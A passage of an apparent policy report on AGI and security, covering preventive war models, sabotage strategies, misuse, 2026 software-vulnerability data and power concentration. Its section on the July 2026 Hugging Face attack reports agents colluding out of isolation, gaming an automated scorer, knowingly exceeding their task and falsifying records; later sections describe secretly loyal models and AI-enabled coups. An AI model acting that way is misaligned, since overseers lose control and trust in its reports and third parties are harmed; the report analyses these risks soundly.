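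Whether rivals could restore deterrence depends partly on how quickly it eroded. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that military technology has always advanced slowly enough for states to protect their ability to retaliate, but that AI could change the pace. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the technology would have advanced as much as it otherwise would in a century, and the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. Moving submarines into lakes would be quicker than designing new ones, but a government would have to see the danger in time.

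Fearon acknowledges that rearmament could be dangerous as well as costly. A state that feared interference with its missiles after launch might program their targets in advance, but then it could not call them back. Hiding bombs in a rival's cities might restore deterrence, but only until someone found one.

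## Whether fear of a rival's AGI could start a war

Even if the first state with AGI could not dominate the others, a rival might attack to stop it from trying. A state that expects to be weaker later may start a preventive war while it still has a good chance of winning. As Rendall and colleagues point out, writers since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth in power. AGI could make that growth more uneven than any earlier technology did, or at least lead governments to expect that it will.

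### Why rivals may fail to make a deal

War destroys what the two sides could have shared, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The stronger state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 to the stronger state and 20 to the weaker, so both would do better under any split that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80.

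Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why states sometimes fail to reach such deals. They may disagree about who would win, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. They may also face a commitment problem, because a state that is gaining power cannot credibly promise not to use it later. If the weaker state will be the stronger one in ten years, it will then want better terms, and no court can hold it to the old ones. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power, because the declining state would need greater concessions now than its rival can make.

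In a simplified model, everything in dispute is worth 1 a year, and a benefit next year is worth *d* times as much as the same benefit today. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p*, but only with probability *p*′ if it waited. The winner keeps everything from then on, and the declining state suffers losses worth *c* from the war. Fighting now is therefore worth *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c* to the declining state.

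If the declining state waits, its rival can offer at most everything for one year. After that, the rival needs to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting from its weaker position, which is *p*′/(1 − *d*) − *c*. The declining state attacks if

(*p* − *dp*′)/(1 − *d*) > 1 + *c*(1 − *d*)

The left side measures how much the state loses by letting its chances fall. The right side is the one-year offer plus what the state saves by putting off the cost of war. With *p* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.9, the results are:

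| Case | *p*′ | *c* | Left side | Right side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss of power, moderate cost | 0.2 | 2 | 5.2 | 1.2 | Attack |
| Small loss of power, moderate cost | 0.65 | 2 | 1.15 | 1.2 | Wait |
| Large loss of power, enormous cost | 0.2 | 50 | 5.2 | 6 | Wait |

A cost of 50, which might represent nuclear war, is enough to prevent an attack even when the state expects to lose most of its power. The case is less close than the formula suggests, because in the formula the rival can push the declining state's payoff down to that of a later war, which is −48. A state that gave in would get 0, so waiting would be worth at least 1, compared with −43 for fighting, and any war that cost more than 6 would be a mistake. This no longer holds if leaders think giving in would be as bad as nuclear war, as they might if they expected a rival's superintelligence to enslave or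 kill their people.

The speed of the shift matters because the states can renegotiate as power shifts. A rival whose economy grows slightly faster each year gains power gradually and can offer concessions in return. An intelligence explosion could move *p*′ from 0.65 to 0.2 between rounds of talks.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could also help states monitor arms control agreements and bind themselves to commitments. But a declining state would be tempted to attack before its rival had AGI, when such help might not yet exist. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike, and an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would expose secrets that a rival could exploit.

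### Leaders act on what they expect

A declining state has to act on its own estimate of *p*′, which may be badly wrong. Suppose its leaders think a rival's AGI will either cut their chance of victory from 0.7 to 0.2 or leave it unchanged. If war costs 2, in the model they attack once they put the chance of that drop above about 11 per cent. They would do so even if the AGI would not have changed the balance.

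In a chapter in the same collection, Karl Mueller's central argument is that stability depends less on how fast states approach AGI, or what it can do, than on what decision-makers believe about both. Even if a disarming first strike is technically impossible, as Fearon thinks, fear of one could still cause a war.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, also of RAND, sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AGI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed a later version in his newsletter, Import AI. He summarised its answer to whether the race makes war more likely as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI". Clark warns that advisers who tell governments how much AI could change may help them prepare, but may also give them a reason to attack.

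So far, leaders in the United States and China do not seem to hold the beliefs that would make war attractive. Mazarr reports that American officials assume their country is ahead and can stay there, while most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. According to IAPS, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that scaling up language models will produce superintelligence. But if they are wrong and find out late, they could face the kind of sudden loss that is most dangerous in the model.

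American politicians have encouraged the idea of a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Rendall and colleagues also quote President Donald Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces. He concedes that the US government has little control over what people expect of AGI, because companies and individuals trying to attract investors have much more influence.

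A government that fears a rival's AGI would still have to decide that an attack would work and be worth the consequences. Mueller describes three ways to persuade it otherwise. A state can protect its AI by hiding, hardening or duplicating data centres, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by sharing technology or being open about its plans. These measures can undermine one another, since a state cannot make its data centres invulnerable and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival.

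Large attacks are the easiest to deter. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, and a government that tried would risk nuclear war. Corrupting software or assassinating a researcher would be cheaper and easier to deny. Mueller warns that if an attacker would lose almost nothing by trying, even a tiny chance of success may justify the attack. The victim might then retaliate more heavily than the attacker expected, which could lead to a war with a very high *c*.

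### Whether a faster race would be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps sees the ambiguous period before AGI as the main danger. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. The problem is worse when nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Between 1945 and 1962, American and Soviet leaders knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could be harder to judge than nuclear forces because much of the progress is in code and data, which, unlike missiles, can't be counted from satellite images.

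Kreps therefore argues that a quicker and more visible approach to AGI might be safer than a slow, secretive one. Governments could publish test results and information about computing power so that rivals knew roughly where they stood. AGI might then help by simulating crises. Before imposing a blockade, for example, a government could use it to estimate how the other side would interpret the move and where escalation might begin. Rival states would need to share some methods and assumptions for their simulations, but not a single machine.

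Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, holds nearly the opposite view in the same collection. He predicts that by the end of 2027, computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He expects competition at this speed to make states and companies neglect safety and security. Cold War rivals had years to develop hotlines, treaties and a shared understanding of deterrence, but the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. A government that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel compelled to strike on incomplete information.

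The two agree that rivals should be able to check what each other is building, but they differ over whether speed helps. Kreps's remedy targets Fearon's first cause of war, disagreement about relative strength. But a commitment problem can cause war even when both sides know exactly how strong they are and will be. Knowing for certain that a rival will have a decisive advantage next year could make an attack more attractive.

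Competition may also prevent the openness that Kreps's argument depends on. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about its research, partly to avoid helping competitors. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves time to agree on what to disclose. If AGI arrives much sooner, the ambiguous period will be short, but the transparency may never come. Brundage has the stronger case on speed, though Kreps is right that slowing down in secret would do little to reassure rivals.

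### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

One response to the commitment problem is to stop either side from gaining so much power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, propose doing this through "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

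Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to overpower everyone else. Other states would therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeded. They might secretly corrupt a training run, in which a developer feeds data through a model to improve it, or physically attack a data centre. Since each side knows that the other would do this, the threat should deter both from trying to dominate through AI. Hendrycks and colleagues combine this deterrence with efforts to keep advanced chips from terrorists and to stay competitive in AI.

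RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised the idea soon after it appeared, and Mazarr restates their objections in a later essay. Neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so is hard to believe. Intelligence about a rival's AI would probably be too poor to justify a war, and nobody knows what level of progress should trigger an attack. The threat might also speed up the race, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the strike.

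Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the nuclear peace. He credits that peace to each side's ability to retaliate, but MAIM asks each side to be ready to strike first, which would keep both searching for signs of a breakthrough "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

The objection about hundreds of targets is strongest against bombing, because sabotaging one training run would require reaching far fewer machines. But the developer could restore a saved copy and continue, so sabotage might delay it by only a few months. A state that relied on sabotage would have to keep attacking, and each attack would add to the risk of exposure and retaliation. The lack of a clear trigger for an attack is harder to overcome, because AI improves continuously and even experts disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

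Mazarr proposes an alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", based on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work. The United States would also gather better intelligence on rival AI, invest enough not to fall far behind and, most important in his view, make its computers and essential services better able to withstand attack.

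In RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy with a similar aim, drawing on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. If a state can survive its rival getting AGI first, it has less to gain from attacking. In the model, resilience raises *p*′ for the state that is behind.

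Resilience works better than MAIM if AGI brings advantages that a defender can counter in time. If AGI brings a sudden, overwhelming advantage, resilience might not be enough, and the temptation to attack would return. Resilience would still help against terrorists and ordinary cyberattacks, so the money a government spent on it would not be wasted.

### When holding back makes sense

Philip Root, also at RAND, used game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) to study how the United States and China might behave. The paper begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. In Root's version, mutual cooperation brings the fastest economic growth, but the two states end up sabotaging each other.

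Root then adds, one at a time, the possibilities that AGI may produce "wonder weapons", that the states may play repeatedly instead of once, and that either may be able to strike first. Each addition makes competition more attractive and the situation less stable. This is true even of repeated play, which often helps people cooperate by letting them punish cheats. The conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals.

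An example with invented payoffs shows why a shared danger can change the outcome. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. In the right-hand column, each state that races creates a risk that lowers both states' payoffs by 1.5.

| Choices | Payoffs without shared danger | Payoffs with shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, −1.5 for the other |
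| Both race | 2 each | −1 each |

Without the danger, a state always does better by racing. With it, a state should hold back if it expects the other to hold back (scoring 3 rather than 2.5), but race if it expects the other to race (scoring −1 rather than −1.5). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. If the danger from each racer lowered both sides' scores by more than 2, holding back would be best whatever the other state did.

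*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is already a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If China's leaders share those assumptions, they have strong reason to stop the United States from winning, by force if necessary. The race would also raise the risks of losing control of AI and of undermining liberal democracy.

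This is a good argument against the view that racing is safe because the prize is so large. But it does not show that either state would hold back, because a shared danger affects behaviour only if both governments believe in it. A government that expects to control its superintelligence will think it faces the payoffs in the middle column.

### How a crisis could become a war

In 2025, Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Lily Hoak examined six ways AI might lead to war, including preventive war. According to a RAND summary, AI might also strengthen a state enough to tempt it into aggression, or make leaders more willing to fight by putting fewer soldiers at risk. Leaders facing unrest over lost jobs might start a conflict abroad to distract the public. AI might also take a military action that nobody intended, or give leaders false or very hawkish advice.

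The four judged these routes unlikely to lead directly to a major war. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons make aggression dangerous, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection. This is a reasonable starting point, since wars between great powers have been rare for 80 years. But the judgement relies on experience from a period when power usually shifted over decades, so it would be weaker if AI produced a decade of progress every year, as some forecasters expect.

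The risk of accidental war is especially hard to judge from history. Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another faster than people can intervene. The term comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Mueller replies that the historical evidence strongly suggests wars do not begin by accident. That evidence comes almost entirely from wars that people had time to decide on, so it is a poor guide to armed forces that react in seconds.

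Governments could avoid the worst version of this danger by keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, and several have promised to do so. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to help launch its missiles if its leaders were killed, and a weaker state might also automate its launches to make sure it could retaliate.

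Keeping a person in charge does not remove all the risk, because AI can affect that person's thinking. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present systems could already do this by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also places the danger in human decisions, though its author does not expect AI to start a nuclear war anytime soon.

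States could also go to war because they misjudge the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues note that tests of AI are imprecise and rivals may reach different conclusions from the same evidence. A secret cyberattack could make this worse, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already disabled some of its weapons. Both sides could then expect to win, which is Fearon's other explanation for war. AI that gave leaders more accurate information could reduce this risk, but only if they trusted it and nobody had tampered with it.

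Rendall and colleagues see three risks in a race to AGI: war, losing the race, and humanity losing control of the AI. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. Earlier arms races did not carry the third risk. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, without provoking China to start. If the United States raced only to avoid being overtaken, it would increase the risks of war and of losing control, and might push China into racing too.

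## Misuse and loss of control

AGI could endanger public order even if no government used it to gain an advantage over others. It could give many more people the means to kill on a large scale. AI systems could also do serious damage that nobody asked for.

### Destructive power in more hands

Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care, because people often learn what an invention can do only after making it, and they cannot un-invent it.

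Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to illustrate what he means by luck. A bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to produce that only states have managed it. He imagines that physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with cheap, common materials. Millions of people could then have destroyed a city, and some would have.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, no authority can make states cooperate on global problems, and human motives vary enough for somebody to want mass destruction. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

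The risk that a weapon is used depends as much on how many people can build it as on how many want to use it. Suppose that each person able to build a certain weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. If 1,000 people can build it, the chance that somebody uses it that year is about 0.1 per cent, but if a million people can, the chance is about 63 per cent. Deterrence would not help much, because an individual who expects to die in the attack or to stay anonymous has less to fear from retaliation than a government with a country to lose. Bostrom therefore considers intense surveillance of everyone and much stronger global government as possible protections, though a bad government could abuse both.

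Fearon, who doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power conquer another, thinks wider access to weapons of mass destruction is the greater danger. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he expects AGI to make biological and chemical weapons easier for individuals and small groups to obtain, and laboratory accidents more likely. He worries slightly less about states, which must consider retaliation and the risk of infecting their own people.

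Terrorists who knew how to make a biological or chemical weapon have still had to produce and deliver it in quantity, which is difficult and gives the authorities more chances to notice. An AI that only gave better advice would leave much of this obstacle in place. A highly infectious pathogen would remove it, because a small release could spread by itself. Fearon cites a review that found experts divided on whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. Amodei is more worried, and warned in June 2026 that biological risks may soon follow cybersecurity risks, according to Free Press Journal's *Biological Risks May Soon Follow*.

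Fearon's other concern is "mass subversion", meaning influence campaigns that spread so much distrust that people can no longer act together. He thinks social media already does this without much help from AI. Subversion could also make weapons more dangerous, since people who trust nobody may refuse a vaccine or ignore a quarantine. The United States and China share an interest in keeping dangerous biology away from terrorists, much as the Cold War rivals did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But open biological research brings far greater benefits than open nuclear research did, and inspectors would struggle to spot forbidden work.

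Fearon's ranking of the dangers depends on his view that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. He also gives less weight to wars that start because leaders wrongly expect deterrence to fail.

### Offence, defence and the speed of repair

AI that makes people more able to cause destruction would not necessarily lead to more of it, because AI can also help defenders. The balance between offence and defence compares the resources needed to cause a given harm with those needed to prevent it. Fearon points out that if AI made attackers much better at breaking into computers, it would presumably also make defenders much better at finding and removing intruders. If both sides had the same AI, the net effect would be unclear.

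Software is easier to defend than the human body. An attacker and a defender look for the same flaws in a program, and once a programmer has fixed one, copying the fix takes almost no effort. A vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured before health workers can give it to billions of people, and the disease spreads in the meantime. An AI that was equally good at designing pathogens and vaccines could still leave defenders months behind.

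Even in software, a fix (or patch) protects only the organisations that install it, and publishing it can reveal the flaw to attackers. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a patch and attackers need 60 days to develop an attack. The hospital is safe from that flaw. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 10 days, the hospital is exposed for 20 days unless it patches three times as fast. That may be too risky, because a faulty patch can crash the systems that keep patients alive.

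### What happened to software security in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for a general release. These organisations used the model to find flaws in important software as part of Project Glasswing.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting a known one, two abilities that commentators often confuse. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

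The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which saves people time.

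*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also reported significant improvement on multi-step attacks in tests on simulated networks. But Quinn, a journalist who covered the tests, noted that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

The number of recorded flaws then rose sharply across the industry. By 13 November the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), while another count gave 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to people searching code with AI. Attackers had exploited only about 1.4 per cent of the flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives the same share for the first half of 2026, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier.

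Even if attackers exploit only a small share of software flaws, attacks can increase when the total number of flaws grows much larger. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco's security researchers found that recorded flaws rose 105 per cent over a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks rose 37 per cent. Microsoft's October update described 1,415 flaws, up from about 100 a month before June, but attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415.

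Evidence on whether attacks are getting faster is mixed. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), attackers exploited roughly 200 software flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in earlier years. But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Greig (2026) reports that Google's researchers found hackers getting better at using AI to study patches and attack organisations that had not yet installed them. Slow patching is therefore becoming more dangerous, even though attackers still ignore most flaws.

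So far, AI seems to have helped defenders more than attackers. VulnCheck found evidence of attackers exploiting only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* quotes the firm's researcher Patrick Garrity as saying that frontier models are more likely to give defenders the advantage. However, the data probably overstate that advantage, because people who look for flaws to fix usually report them, while criminals keep them secret. A flaw that criminals found with AI might never appear among the 1,061.

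Defenders have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

These figures make the repair effort look worse than it is. Most of the findings are candidates that nobody has confirmed. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. But human attention is scarce. Many maintainers of free software are volunteers, and VulnCheck reports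 that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service.

The backlog of unrepaired flaws behaves like the stock of displaced workers in the earlier model. Here *s* is the number of real flaws that researchers find each year, and *a* is the rate of repair. AI has sharply raised *s*, but *a* still depends on people checking reports and installing patches.

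The backlog may eventually shrink. Cisco's researchers expect the surge in recorded flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. Software might then be safer than before, but the danger is greatest until that happens. By this report's definitions, the effects in 2026 were disruption, because the usual methods of reporting and patching flaws kept working under strain. Anthropic also helped somewhat by giving defenders Mythos Preview first. Such a head start may not last long, since open-weight models are only some months behind.

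### The attack on Hugging Face

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI met the first part of this definition when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, against OpenAI's wishes.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, and they were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack.

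Mistakes in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and this effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but still joined in. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of what they did, though only on a small scale. Much of this falsification was meant to get round a check that, as METR understood it, OpenAI had never put in place.

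The findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The data did not capture all the relevant activity. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

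Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Activity declined as many of the agents' runs ended, so the incident was a serious failure of containment but not a lasting loss of control.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated developers' or users' intentions. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) notes that the autonomous cyberattacks disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all happened in tests for which the companies had deliberately removed safeguards.

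People who agree on the facts have drawn different lessons from them. One of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence). The economist Joshua Gans had argued that society should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. After reading METR's report, he concluded in *It’s worse* (2026) that this evidence had arrived.

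Others object to the idea that the agents rebelled. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls “rogue” an unhelpful way of treating software as human. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026), Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues describe what happened as “reward hacking”, in which a system performs a task in a way its designers did not intend, and say even robot vacuum cleaners do this. They argue that OpenAI is fully responsible because it trained its models to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards and supervised them inadequately.

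They are right about responsibility, and their account suggests better supervision as a practical remedy, but the label does not make the behaviour less dangerous. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that a system can cause great harm without being conscious or hostile, since the harm depends on its capabilities and safeguards. Hundreds of capable agents that cheat together can break into a company, which is far more harmful than the dirt left on the floor by a vacuum cleaner that cheats.

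### Whether a much larger disaster could follow

Amodei worries that a swarm with greater abilities and similar faults could cause a catastrophe. In September 2026, he wrote that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That period begins in March 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

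An increase from minimal damage to hundreds of billions of dollars would be enormous. At METR's measured pace, time horizons would grow only about tenfold even in a full year. But damage could grow much faster than ability if an attack spread by itself, because a modest improvement in hacking could turn a contained attack into a global one. Suppose each hijacked computer leads to the hijacking of *R* more before its owner cleans it. Starting with 1,000 computers, an *R* of 0.9 produces about 10,000 victims in total before the attack dies out. If *R* is 1.1, the attack keeps growing until it runs short of vulnerable computers.

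Defenders can lower *R* by patching faster, dividing up networks and removing intruders sooner. They will have better AI too, and the internet contains many kinds of software with different flaws, so taking over all of it in a year seems unlikely. Amodei gives no model or probability. But the low rate of exploitation in 2026 is only limited reassurance. Human criminals ignore most flaws because exploiting them takes time and may not pay, whereas a large swarm of agents might try far more of them.

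Hattiangadi and colleagues replied to Amodei and others in November that any rational estimate of the probability of an AI apocalypse should be minuscule. They argue that such fears depend on AGI arriving soon, and that nobody can say how to build it. Companies expect AI to find a way, but Hattiangadi and colleagues see no reason why it should if people don't know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves. Progress could also stall on hardware, data or a missing idea in cognitive science. They think the energy AI companies use in the race for AGI is a greater danger, because it could speed up climate change.

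Their doubts justify uncertainty about AGI, but not a probability close to zero. The lack of a precise plan is weak evidence that something will not happen, since inventors often lack one until shortly before they succeed. AI has also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve, so what people don't know does not reliably limit what machines can find. Amodei's botnet could arise without AGI, from agents that are better at hacking than those of July 2026 but no better at staying within their instructions.

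The reply is stronger against people who treat the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI will destroy humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki break the path to that outcome into steps. A hazardous process has to affect the real world and spread widely, people have to fail to stop it, and civilisation has to be unable to recover. Evidence for one step does not establish the others. The July attack affected the real world, but it did not become a widespread disaster, and people and institutions recovered easily.

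Amodei's botnet would come closer to destabilising the world, but would not necessarily do so. Damage of several hundred billion dollars would be less than 1 per cent of a year's world output, and most economies could absorb it if engineers removed the botnet within weeks. If the botnet kept returning, and hospitals, payment systems and power grids could not work without the infected networks, governments might lose the means to repair the damage.

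## Concentrated power and weakened institutions

A government that wants to rob or imprison its own people needs soldiers to follow the orders, officials to draw up the lists, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both. Any of them can refuse, which gives ordinary people some power over their rulers. AGI could take that power away by doing the work in their place.

People visibly steer a country by voting, striking and boycotting, but governments and firms also serve people because they cannot run without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The historian Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive partly because they needed taxes, labour and soldiers. A state that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and one that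 wanted a willing army had reason to extend political rights. Even a totalitarian ruler needs guards and has to worry about what they think. Similarly, firms have to offer high pay and good conditions when skilled workers are scarce.

### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, take over an established democracy. Coups have always needed many helpers, and any of them might refuse or expose the plot. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The plot then has about a 0.6 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI can do the work of 90 of the officers, the chance rises to about 60 per cent.

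Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could let a person or small group take power without human helpers. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to him, and the model could build the same loyalty into successors it helped develop, one of which an army might then deploy. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill in hacking, planning, persuasion and weapons design to gain power before anyone could respond.

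Disloyal robots could not seize a capital until armies relied on them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a fully automated drone army still sounds like science fiction. Exclusive access to the most capable models could be a danger sooner, because the leading companies already have stronger models than the ones they release.

It is also uncertain whether automated armies would make coups easier. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), point out that fewer people would have to agree to an order, but that programmers could write limits into a machine's code, which may bind it more tightly than social norms bind a soldier. Amodei wants autonomous weapons to be accountable to courts and legislatures, perhaps with a judge able to switch them off, and would ban their domestic use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control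 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI could allow the kind of human disobedience that has helped to prevent nuclear war. It suggests that countries might even want to insist that their adversaries keep people in control.

A coup plotter would also have to trust the AI. One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* commented that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, since the plotter could not easily use people to control it. After the attack on Hugging Face, a careful plotter would have good reason to hesitate, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway, possibly leaving no human in charge.

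### Why governments might stop investing in people

Drago and Laine are more concerned with what happens when those in power no longer need anyone else. Their argument has four premises:

1. States and companies look after ordinary people mainly because people bring them revenue or can threaten their hold on power.
2. AI that replaces human labour would provide the revenue instead.
3. Spending on people's education, health and freedom would then stop paying for itself.
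4. Competition would punish states and companies that kept spending the money.

They conclude that powerful organisations would lose their incentive to invest in people, and call this the "intelligence curse".

An example with invented numbers illustrates the third premise. A government spends $100,000 on a child's schooling, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $400,000. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets back $120,000. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $100,000, the government gets back only $30,000. It may still fund the schooling, but only for non-financial reasons.

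The name comes from the "resource curse", the disputed claim that countries rich in natural resources do worse in the long run. Richard Auty coined the term in 1993, according to Krugman. The political version of the claim, which is the relevant one for AGI, is that a ruler who can live off oil revenue needs taxpayers less and has less reason to listen to them.

### What oil states show

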